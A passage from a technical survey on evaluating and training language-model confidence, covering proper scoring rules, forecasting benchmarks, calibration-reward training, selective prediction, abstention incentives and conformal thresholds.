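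The two proper rules differ most in how much they penalize confident errors. If a model is wrong at 99% confidence, its Brier penalty is 0.98 and its logarithmic penalty is 4.6. At 99.99% confidence, the Brier penalty barely changes, but the logarithmic penalty doubles to 9.2, and at 100% it is infinite.

### What goes into a Brier score

Sorting the answers into groups with the same confidence splits the Brier score into three parts:

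$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}}$$

Here n_k is the number of answers in group k, N is the total, c_k is the group's confidence, a_k is its share of right answers, and ā is the share of right answers overall.

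Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy, so it rises when the model gives different confidences to answers with different chances of being right. Outcome uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
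|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| Model B | 0.1975 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.1975 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.1975 |

Calibration error accounts for all of B's score and none of A's. Rescaling B's confidence could remove that error. According to *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, the Brier score is popular largely because it splits so simply into calibration and discrimination.

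### The case for one proper score

If a researcher can publish only one number about a model's confidence, a proper score such as the Brier score is the best choice. A model can get a perfect ECE by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, and a perfect AUROC with confidence that is far too low, but neither method gives a good Brier score.

The Brier score also has a practical meaning. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its confidence is above a cutoff t. She loses t if she accepts a wrong answer and 1 − t if she rejects a right one. A cautious user with a cutoff of 0.9 loses nine times as much from accepting a wrong answer as from rejecting a right one. With these losses, accepting an answer is the better choice exactly when its chance of being right is above t.

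If the answer is right, only users with cutoffs above c reject it. If it is wrong, only users with cutoffs below c accept it. Averaged over all cutoffs from 0 to 1, their losses are

$$\int_c^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-c)^2}{2} \qquad \int_0^c t\,dt = \frac{c^2}{2}$$

These are half the Brier penalties for a right answer and a wrong one. So the Brier score is a fair summary when nobody knows how cautious the users will be. The logarithmic score averages the same losses but gives each cutoff a weight of 1/[t(1 − t)], so very strict and very lenient users count much more.

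### Where proper scores mislead

This difference in weights means that two proper scores can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose two models each get 99 answers right out of 100. One gives 90% confidence for every answer, and the other gives 100%. Their Brier scores are 0.018 and 0.010, so the second model looks better. Their logarithmic scores are 0.13 and infinity, so the first looks better. The Brier ranking seems sensible for a pub quiz, but the logarithmic ranking is safer for drug doses, where a pharmacist might skip the check on any answer marked certain.

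Scores from different question sets also can't be compared directly. A model that always states its true average accuracy as its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but its Brier score is 0.25 on a test where it is right half the time and 0.0475 on one where it is right 95% of the time. *An IRT forecasting model* notes that human forecasters' average Brier scores likewise depend on which events they choose to forecast. It proposes estimating each person's expertise and each event's difficulty together.

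A simpler remedy is a skill score, which divides the model's Brier score by the score for always stating the average accuracy and subtracts the result from 1. A gets 0 and B gets 1 − 0.1975/0.24 = 0.18. This adjusts for accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the right and wrong answers in one test were harder to tell apart than in another.

A single Brier score also doesn't show what went wrong. Suppose another model gives 80% confidence to five answers, of which four are right, and 40% to five others, of which two are right. This model is calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.20, almost the same as B's. Rescaling the confidence levels could reduce B's score to 0 but couldn't improve this model's score. Publishing the three parts of the score separately would show the difference.

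A language model chooses the answer that it then rates, so it can score well on confidence even when its answers are wrong. A model that replied "banana" to every question about capitals, with 0% confidence, would get a perfect Brier score of 0. A report that gives a proper score for confidence should therefore give accuracy too.

### Scores that are not probabilities

Brier scores and ECE need confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, but many uncertainty measures have no upper limit. Huang and colleagues propose rank-calibration for such measures. It requires only that answers with lower uncertainty be better on average, and it measures departures from that order.

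Let q(u) be the average quality of answers with uncertainty u. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is

$$\text{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_U\,\bigl|\,P(q(U') \ge q(U)) - P(U' \le U)\,\bigr|$$

where U is the uncertainty of one randomly chosen answer and U′ that of another. An answer whose uncertainty is among the lowest 10% should have an expected quality among the highest 10%.

In practice, researchers sort the answers by uncertainty into groups of equal size, then compare each group's rank by uncertainty with its rank by average quality. Suppose five groups, from least to most uncertain, have average qualities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The second and third groups are in the wrong order. Of the four groups other than the second, one (1/4) has lower uncertainty and two (2/4) have higher quality, so the second group's gap is 0.25. The third group's gap is also 0.25, and the rest have none. The RCE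 is the average gap across the five groups, 0.5/5 = 0.10.

Multiplying every uncertainty score by 100 would not change the rank-calibration error (RCE). The method also accepts quality scores between 0 and 1, so no cutoff is needed to count an answer as right. Huang and colleagues prove that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, an uncertainty measure with an RCE of 0 can be turned into calibrated confidence without changing the order of the answers.

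In their tests, the best measure depended on the questions. They compared an answer's negative log probability with semantic entropy, the spread of sampled answers across meanings, for the model Llama-2-chat. Semantic entropy did better on the Natural Questions set, with an RCE of 0.069 against 0.211, but log probability did better on SQuAD, with 0.053 against 0.210.

Rank-calibration doesn't replace AUROC, however. Models A and B both have an RCE of 0, B because its order is perfect and A because it has only one level of confidence, which can't be out of order. A measure that varies continuously but carries no information gets an RCE of 0.5, so rounding all its values to one number would turn a bad score into a perfect one. RCE also uses only ranks, so a swap between groups with qualities of 0.81 and 0.80 counts the same as a swap between groups with qualities of 0.81 and 0.20.

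### Forecasting future events

A model may have seen the answers to an ordinary test during training. Questions about the future remove this problem, because nobody knows the answers when the model makes its forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which models estimate the probability of future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Half its questions come from data series such as stock prices and half from prediction markets and similar platforms.

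Tests on events that have already happened are weaker evidence, because a web search can turn up pages written afterwards. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes one such test in which leaked information affected 1.65% of the search results. ForecastBench also rules out the "banana" trick, because every forecaster must give probabilities for events someone else chose.

Models are compared with a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had the best Brier score of any model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, at 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity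 with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Cassi's system, which searches the web and combines forecasts from several models, also ranked above superforecasters on market questions. On 11 August, Cassi had a Brier Index of 76.6 and superforecasters had 75.6, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines the index as (1 − √Brier) × 100%, so always saying 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. The corresponding Brier scores are about 0.055 for Cassi and 0.060 for superforecasters.

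Taking the square root makes the index easier to read, but the index is then no longer guaranteed to be proper. On a single question, it equals 100% minus the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, and penalizing forecasters by that difference rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error after a reader pointed it out, and explained that the rankings are unaffected. The leaderboard takes the square root of each forecaster's average, which leaves their order unchanged.

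ForecastBench also shows why scores are hard to compare across question sets. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported a Brier score on market questions of about 0.039 for superforecasters and about 0.059 for the best AI. By August the superforecasters' score had risen to 0.060, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. Each leaderboard score is the difference between the forecaster's error and the market's error on the same questions, plus the market's average error on all questions. Dominus shows that this average rose by 37% in four months, which made the superforecasters' published score worse.

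Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objected to the claim of parity because forecasters see the market's price for each event, and one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the result, but Dominus found support for the concern. Copying the price would score about 70.9 on the index, higher than the institute's own test models, which typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Cassi and the superforecasters beat the market when each was tested individually, but no entry did after the analysis corrected for 527 simultaneous tests.

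In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports a similar result from a separate contest. Ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot.

AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters on these questions. They are mostly specialized systems, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. A good forecasting score doesn't show that a chatbot's stated confidence in a remembered fact is reliable, because forecasting systems look up evidence and often average many estimates.

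### Training on a proper score

A proper score can be part of a model's training as well as its evaluation. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question, answers it, reasons about how uncertain the answer is and states a confidence. Its reward is

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

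Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning bases the reward only on y, whether the answer is correct, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and stated confidence has no effect.

The Brier penalty alone would reward "banana" at 0%. Adding y fixes this, as the earlier algebra shows. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

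The best confidence is still c = p, which gives an expected reward of p². This grows with p, so the model should give the answer most likely to be right. If Canberra has a 60% chance of being right and Sydney 30%, their best expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09, while an answer with no chance of being right, such as "banana", earns 0.

The logarithmic score doesn't work in the same formula, because with honest confidence Canberra would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, less than the 0 for "banana". Damani and colleagues prove that the formula works with other proper scores if their penalties are bounded and correctness has a suitable weight.

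They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions, ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
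| Similar questions, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Other sets, ordinary training | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Other sets, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The figures for ordinary training on similar questions match those of a model that is 63% accurate and always claims certainty. If the RLCR model had stated 62% confidence, its overall accuracy, for every answer, its Brier score would have been about 0.235. Most of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21 could therefore have come from learning its overall accuracy, and only the last 0.025 or so required telling right answers from wrong ones.

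The reward improved calibration more than the extra reasoning did. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when they told it to skip that reasoning.

RLCR didn't have the best results in every comparison. The researchers also trained a second model to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right. After training on math problems, this predictor had an AUROC of 0.78 on math, compared with 0.67 for RLCR, and both had an ECE of 0.10. However, running two models takes more compute. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

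Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, later found a larger loss of accuracy when they trained three models on math problems. Math accuracy was 54.8% with RLCR versus 56.9% with ordinary training for Qwen2.5-7B, 66.0% versus 66.6% for Qwen3-8B, and 52.1% versus 59.5% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. This doesn't contradict the proof, which describes the best possible behavior under the reward but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

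Lee and Lee propose a modified reward for which the model also states a confidence r in its reasoning. They subtract a multiple of (c − r)² from the reward when the answer is right, and a multiple of r² when it is wrong. The Llama model's accuracy recovered to 56.7%, and its ECE on math fell from 0.29 under RLCR to 0.25. On unfamiliar subjects, ECE for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.20 to 0.16, but AUROC stayed at 0.54, so the model's confidence was hardly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

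The extra penalty also means that the reward is no longer proper. If both multiples are 1, the expected reward is highest when

$$r = pc \qquad c = \frac{p}{1 + p(1-p)}$$

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the best confidence to state is then about 48%. Smaller multiples would reduce this bias but not remove it. A general push toward lower numbers could explain part of the better calibration on unfamiliar subjects, where the models were already overconfident.

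## Selective prediction, or answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a system gives the user a model's answer if the model's confidence reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. A threshold of 80% lets through all of Model B's right answers and none of its wrong ones, because B's confidence is 95% when it is right and 70% when it is wrong. Model A's confidence is always 60%, so any threshold lets through either all of its answers or none.

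### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. If c_i is the confidence in answer i, y_i is its correctness label and τ is the threshold, then

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}}{N} \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau,\; y_i = 0\}}{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}}$$

where # means "the number of answers for which" and N is the number of questions.

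Lowering the threshold raises coverage. A plot of the risk at each level of coverage is called the risk-coverage curve. B's curve stays at zero until coverage reaches 60%. The seventh answer is wrong, so the risk jumps to 1/7, or 14%, and it climbs to 40% at full coverage. A's curve is flat at 40%. All A's answers are tied in confidence, so the system can answer half the questions only by choosing them at random, and on average 40% of the chosen answers will be wrong.

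| Coverage | 30% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected risk, Model A | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Risk, Model B | 0% | 0% | 14% | 25% | 33% | 40% |

A company that can accept errors in 5% of its answers could answer 60% of these questions with model B but none with model A, even though the two models have the same accuracy.

### The area under the curve

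To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. A's AURC is 0.40, and B's would be about 0.09 on a long test with the same proportions of answers.

The area depends on the model's accuracy as well as the quality of its confidence. A model that gets 95% of its answers right and assigns confidence at random has an area of 0.05. This is better than B's area, even though B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

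The same thing happens with real models, where a more accurate model can get the better area despite having worse confidence scores. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3 and PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They measured the area under the mirror-image curve, which plots accuracy against the share of questions refused, so a larger area is better. One confidence score for GPT-3 had an AUROC of 0.405, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance, while one for PaLM-2 had 0.532. GPT-3 still had the larger area, 0.498 against 0.486, because it got 67% of the questions right, compared with 58% for PaLM-2.

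Ren and colleagues also found a simple way to improve PaLM-2's confidence scores. They had been asking the model to choose among several of its own answers, which forced it to pick one even when all were wrong. When they added "none of the above" as an option and used its probability as a measure of doubt, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.73, while accuracy stayed at 58%.

A second problem with AURC is that it gives a lot of weight to a few confident errors. Suppose two methods each rank the same ten answers by confidence, and eight of the answers are right. The first method ranks the two wrong answers first and last, and the second ranks them fifth and sixth. Both methods rank the wrong answer higher in 8 of the 16 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so both have an AUROC of 0.5. But their AURCs are 0.30 and 0.15. The first method's AURC is higher because its top-ranked answer is wrong, which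 makes the risk 100% when the system gives one answer, 50% when it gives two and 33% when it gives three.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed dividing by all the questions instead of only the answered ones. They call the result generalized risk:

$$\text{generalized risk}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau,\; y_i = 0\}}{N}$$

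A single wrong answer at the top of a ranking of ten now counts as 10%, however few answers the system gives. The area under this curve (AUGRC) is 0.11 for both methods in the example. Traub and colleagues show that on a large test it depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}) \times \text{acc} \times (1 - \text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{acc})^2$$

This gives 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20 for A and 0 + 0.08 = 0.08 for B. Both get the 0.08 because they are wrong 40% of the time, and no confidence score can remove it. A gets the extra 0.12 because its confidence is uninformative. AUGRC therefore still mixes accuracy with confidence, but a reader can separate them.

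Switching from AURC to AUGRC changes which methods look best. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of scoring confidence on six sets of images, and the top three changed on five of the six. On one set of small photographs, one method was more accurate than another and ranked its answers better by confidence, yet had a worse AURC. This was due to a handful of its 446 errors, on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabeled. A mistake in an answer key could worsen a language model's AURC in the same way.

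However, AUGRC shares AUROC's weakness of treating all parts of the ranking alike. In the example, the top four answers include one error under the first method and none under the second. AURC reflects this difference, but AUGRC doesn't. Traub and colleagues also keep ordinary risk for systems with a fixed threshold, because a patient who receives an answer wants to know how often such answers are wrong. For a particular use, the risk at the required coverage is more informative than either area.

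### Setting the price of a wrong answer

The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p - t}{1 - t}$$

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when p, the chance of being right, is above the threshold t. A penalty of 1 point corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 to 0.75 and a penalty of 9 to 0.9. With no penalty the threshold is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score.

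Suppose A and B answer only when their stated confidence is above t:

| Threshold t | Penalty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | answers all ten: 6 − 4 = 2 | answers all ten: 6 − 4 = 2 |
| 0.65 | 1.86 | abstains: 0 | answers all ten: 6 − 7.4 = −1.4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | abstains: 0 | answers six: 6 |

At a threshold of 0.75, B benefits from its better discrimination. At 0.65, B does worse than a model that refuses everything, because it assigns 70% confidence to answers that are all wrong and therefore gives them. To follow a threshold set by someone else, a model needs calibrated confidence as well as the ability to rank its answers well by confidence. Good ranking is enough if the system can set its own threshold using B's past answers.

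Subtracting wrong answers from right ones, as Jackson and colleagues do in their net score for AA-Omniscience, sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and so the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon both score 46 this way. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would give Claude Fable 5.1 about 2 and Gemini 4 Argon about 42.

### Why models guess

Most tests of language models have no penalty at all, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why models keep making things up. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, published a revised version in *Nature* the following year. Their argument runs as follows:

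1. Learning to predict text leaves a model with gaps in its knowledge, which it fills with plausible errors.
2. A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know".
3. Most influential tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
4. Under that scoring, a guess always has a better expected score than abstaining.
5. Developers train and select models to score well on those tests.
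6. So models learn to guess.

The claim about gaps in knowledge rests on a theorem. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half of them random falsehoods. One can use a model to sort the pile by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write many falsehoods:

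$$\text{share of errors written} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{share sorted wrongly} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures miscalibration at the cutoff. For a birthday that never appeared in training, the model can tell valid statements from false ones no better than a coin toss, so it misclassifies half of them. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is only 1/364. If the model is also calibrated, nearly every such date it writes must be wrong.

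How often this comes up depends on how many facts the training text mentions only once. Alan Turing found that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays in fresh text will be new to the model. A calibrated model gives that much probability to unseen birthdays, and it gets almost all of them wrong because it has no information about them. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the training text repeats them many times.

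Errors are still avoidable after further training. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers from a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never errs, but it is useless for predicting text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, adds that better knowledge alone can't solve the problem, because no one could find the answers to some questions.

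Kalai and colleagues reviewed how ten tests from influential leaderboards, including Humanity's Last Exam, treat abstention. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply and a 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains made-up facts.

The mathematics of guessing is then trivial. A random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version, show what this does to a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

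| | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone. But when both models were instructed to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, so abstaining had been lowering GPT-5-mini's accuracy.

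Kalai and colleagues don't think that more hallucination tests would help much, because developers would still care about the many tests that reward guessing. They would rather change the existing tests so that each question states the penalty for a wrong answer. The model can then guess when the penalty is zero and hold back when it is high, as students do in exams. India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT used such penalties. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. It should be 3.)

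### What happened when models knew the penalty

The *Nature* version also tests a simple safeguard on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. A model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first one, and if they don't, it abstains. Without any mention of scoring in the question, the results were:

| | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Right minus wrong | Right minus wrong with safeguard |
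|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

With the safeguard, every model was less accurate but did better on the score that penalizes errors. A developer trying to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave the safeguard out.

Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring in each question. With a threshold of 0.5, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 even without the safeguard, and the safeguard improved all four models further. When there was no penalty, they used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers, because abstaining can't raise accuracy. They report that the safeguard helped here too, raising Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.73. That gain comes from having a second try, so it provides little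 evidence about whether stating the scoring encourages developers to adopt abstention.

At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, the models abstained more often, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by refusing every question. Even when a model is given the penalty for a mistake, it still has to estimate how likely it is to make one. The queries date from February 2026, and newer models may do better.

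### Doubts about the argument

A model can be wrong without guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model may repeat a familiar misconception, or that its "wrong" answer may be a valid one missing from the answer key. If a model has learned a falsehood from thousands of web pages and gives it a 95% probability, a penalty of 9 won't stop it from answering. Kalai and colleagues accept that errors in training text cause further errors, so their explanation covers only the mistakes that a model has some reason to doubt, and nobody has a good estimate of what share of mistakes those are.

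The theory's notion of truth can also look odd. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, a "fact" is anything that the source of the training text could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 paper avoids this by letting the errors be any set of statements and assuming that the training text contains none of them. The theorem then applies to real falsehoods, but no real training text meets the assumption. Kalai and colleagues reply that worse training text should only produce more errors, which is plausible, though they don't prove it.

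The claim that models guess because developers pursue test scores has the least direct evidence. The SimpleQA experiment shows that developers have an incentive to make models guess, but not that they act on it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which declined 63% of the questions and scored lower than o4-mini as a result. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, tended to abstain when its confidence fell below 38.6%, even though the instructions gave no threshold. A model that maximized only accuracy would never abstain. Gemma acted more as if a right answer gained one point and a wrong answer lost about 0.63.

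On the other hand, the incentive to guess can affect models even without leaderboards, because ordinary reinforcement learning often rewards lucky guesses too. Calibration improved greatly when Damani and colleagues changed that reward. Rewarding guesses probably causes some false answers, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main cause.

Even a perfect penalty would not account for useful replies that fall between an answer and a refusal. For example, "sometime in autumn" may help someone planning a birthday party. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something, so a model that handles stated penalties well might still choose badly when it has to infer the stakes.

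### Questions that nobody can answer

Tests such as SimpleQA contain only questions with known answers, so they measure whether a model abstains when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Other tests add questions that no model should answer directly. The best known is AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta released in 2025. It combines 20 sets of questions, including questions with unknown answers, questions with false premises, and questions that leave out necessary information, such as a math problem that asks for a train's arrival time but omits its speed.

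Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at it on average, even in math and science, where such training helps most with answerable questions. This fits the argument about incentives, since that training usually rewards reaching a final answer and seldom includes problems without one. A carefully written instruction made models abstain more often but didn't solve the problem. The models tested are now more than a year old, so the figures are poor evidence about current ones.

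A model that recognizes when a question lacks necessary information may still fail to recognize when it doesn't know a fact. For example, it could notice every missing speed in a math problem and still invent people's birthdays. A model that refuses every question would get a perfect score on a test with only unanswerable questions, so a fair test has to include answerable questions and count needless refusals.

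### Promising an error rate

Conformal methods choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. The user picks an acceptable error rate, and the method uses a calibration set, a sample of questions with known answers, to find a threshold that meets it. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) uses a version called learn-then-test, which treats each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test.

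Suppose a company wants to be 95% sure that no more than 10% of its answers are wrong. It tries a confidence threshold of 0.8, and 100 calibration answers pass. If the true error rate were 10%, five or fewer of these answers would be wrong 5.8% of the time, which is above the 5% that 95% confidence allows. Four or fewer would be wrong 2.4% of the time, so the threshold qualifies if at most four are wrong. If the company tries many thresholds, it generally needs stronger evidence for each, because one of them might pass by luck.

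B's six right answers out of six fall far short of this standard, because a model with a 10% error rate would get six in a row right 53% of the time. The company would need 29 right answers in a row to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 10%, and 299 to be equally sure that it is below 1%. The guarantee also doesn't set a minimum coverage. No threshold would qualify for Model A, so the system could meet the guarantee only by refusing every question.

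Jiang and colleagues try to avoid refusals by making answers vaguer. Their system samples many answers to a question, such as when Brexit happened, and groups them by meaning. It starts with the most common answer, perhaps 2020, and adds the nearest alternatives, such as 2019, to form larger sets. A language model then writes a claim that covers each set, and the system uses the calibration questions to determine how large the set must be. Abstaining is treated as the vaguest possible answer, one that rules nothing out. Jiang and colleagues report that this method made a 7-billion-parameter model more accurate than GPT-4o on a hard set of factual questions. But vaguer answers are easier to get right, so the comparison also needs a measure of how specific the answers are.

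The guarantee depends on new questions coming from the same source as the calibration questions. Suppose 90% of the accepted calibration answers were to easy questions, with a 2% error rate, and 10% were to hard ones, with a 25% error rate. The overall error rate is 4.3%, well within the guaranteed limit. If the questions change so that half of the accepted answers are to hard ones, the error rate rises to 13.5% and exceeds the limit, even though the model and the threshold are the same.

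Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average error rate. A user who asked only hard questions would have got wrong answers 25% of the time from the start.

### Thresholds that do not transfer

The right threshold depends on where the confidence comes from as well as on the questions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the share of samples that answered Canberra from 0.60 to 0.78, so a system with a threshold of 0.75 would refuse the question at the first setting and answer it at the second. The same problem arises when a company replaces one model with another, because an answer with a stated confidence of 70% is probably right if it comes from a calibrated model but wrong if it comes from Model B.

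A company therefore has to reset its threshold after each such change, as it would any other calibration correction. This can be a lot of work when new models come out every few weeks.

### Refusing the questions that matter

Suppose a clinic's assistant receives 900 questions about opening hours and parking, and would answer 99% of them correctly. It also receives 100 questions about whether two drugs are safe together, and would answer 60% of those correctly. If it answers only the first kind, it has a coverage of 90% and a risk of 1%. Both figures look excellent even though no patient who asked about drugs got an answer.

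Refusing may still be the right decision here, if the assistant can pass the question to a pharmacist. If it can't, the patient might take both drugs anyway. The usual penalty rule assumes that abstaining costs nothing. If it costs a points and a wrong answer costs L, answering is better when

$$p > \frac{L - a}{1 + L}$$

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.75 when abstaining is free but only 0.5 when abstaining loses 1 point. A model that applied the same threshold to questions about parking and questions about drugs would be using the wrong threshold for at least one of them. Reports should therefore break coverage down by type of question or weight it by how much each question matters.

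### Gains on average, losses for some

Abstaining can raise a system's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for some users. This happens when the model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones for a particular group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are about people who share a name with somebody famous. The model has high confidence in its wrong answers to these questions, because its training data contains a lot about the famous person, and low confidence in its right ones.

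| | All answers | Accuracy | Answers above the threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other questions | 900 | 90% | 700 | 98% |
| Shared names | 100 | 60% | 20 | 40% |
| Total | 1,000 | 87% | 720 | 96% |

The threshold raises overall accuracy from 87% to 96%. On questions about people with a famous name, the system now refuses four out of five and gets most of the rest wrong. The risk-coverage curve for all 1,000 questions would not show this.

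Erik Jones and colleagues found this pattern in real systems in their 2020 paper *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They tested models that classify images or text on five datasets. Abstaining generally improved average accuracy but widened the gaps between groups, and for some groups accuracy fell as the model abstained more. The effect was worst where a model relied on a cue that usually points to the right answer but misleads for one group, as a famous name does here. In models trained to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for every group.

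## Semantic entropy, or how far sampled answers differ in meaning

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers to a question differ in meaning. If a model names a different city each time it is asked for a country's capital, it is probably guessing. A system can use this measure to identify doubtful answers and withhold them.

### From ten answers to one number

Entropy is 0 when one outcome has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads more evenly over more outcomes.

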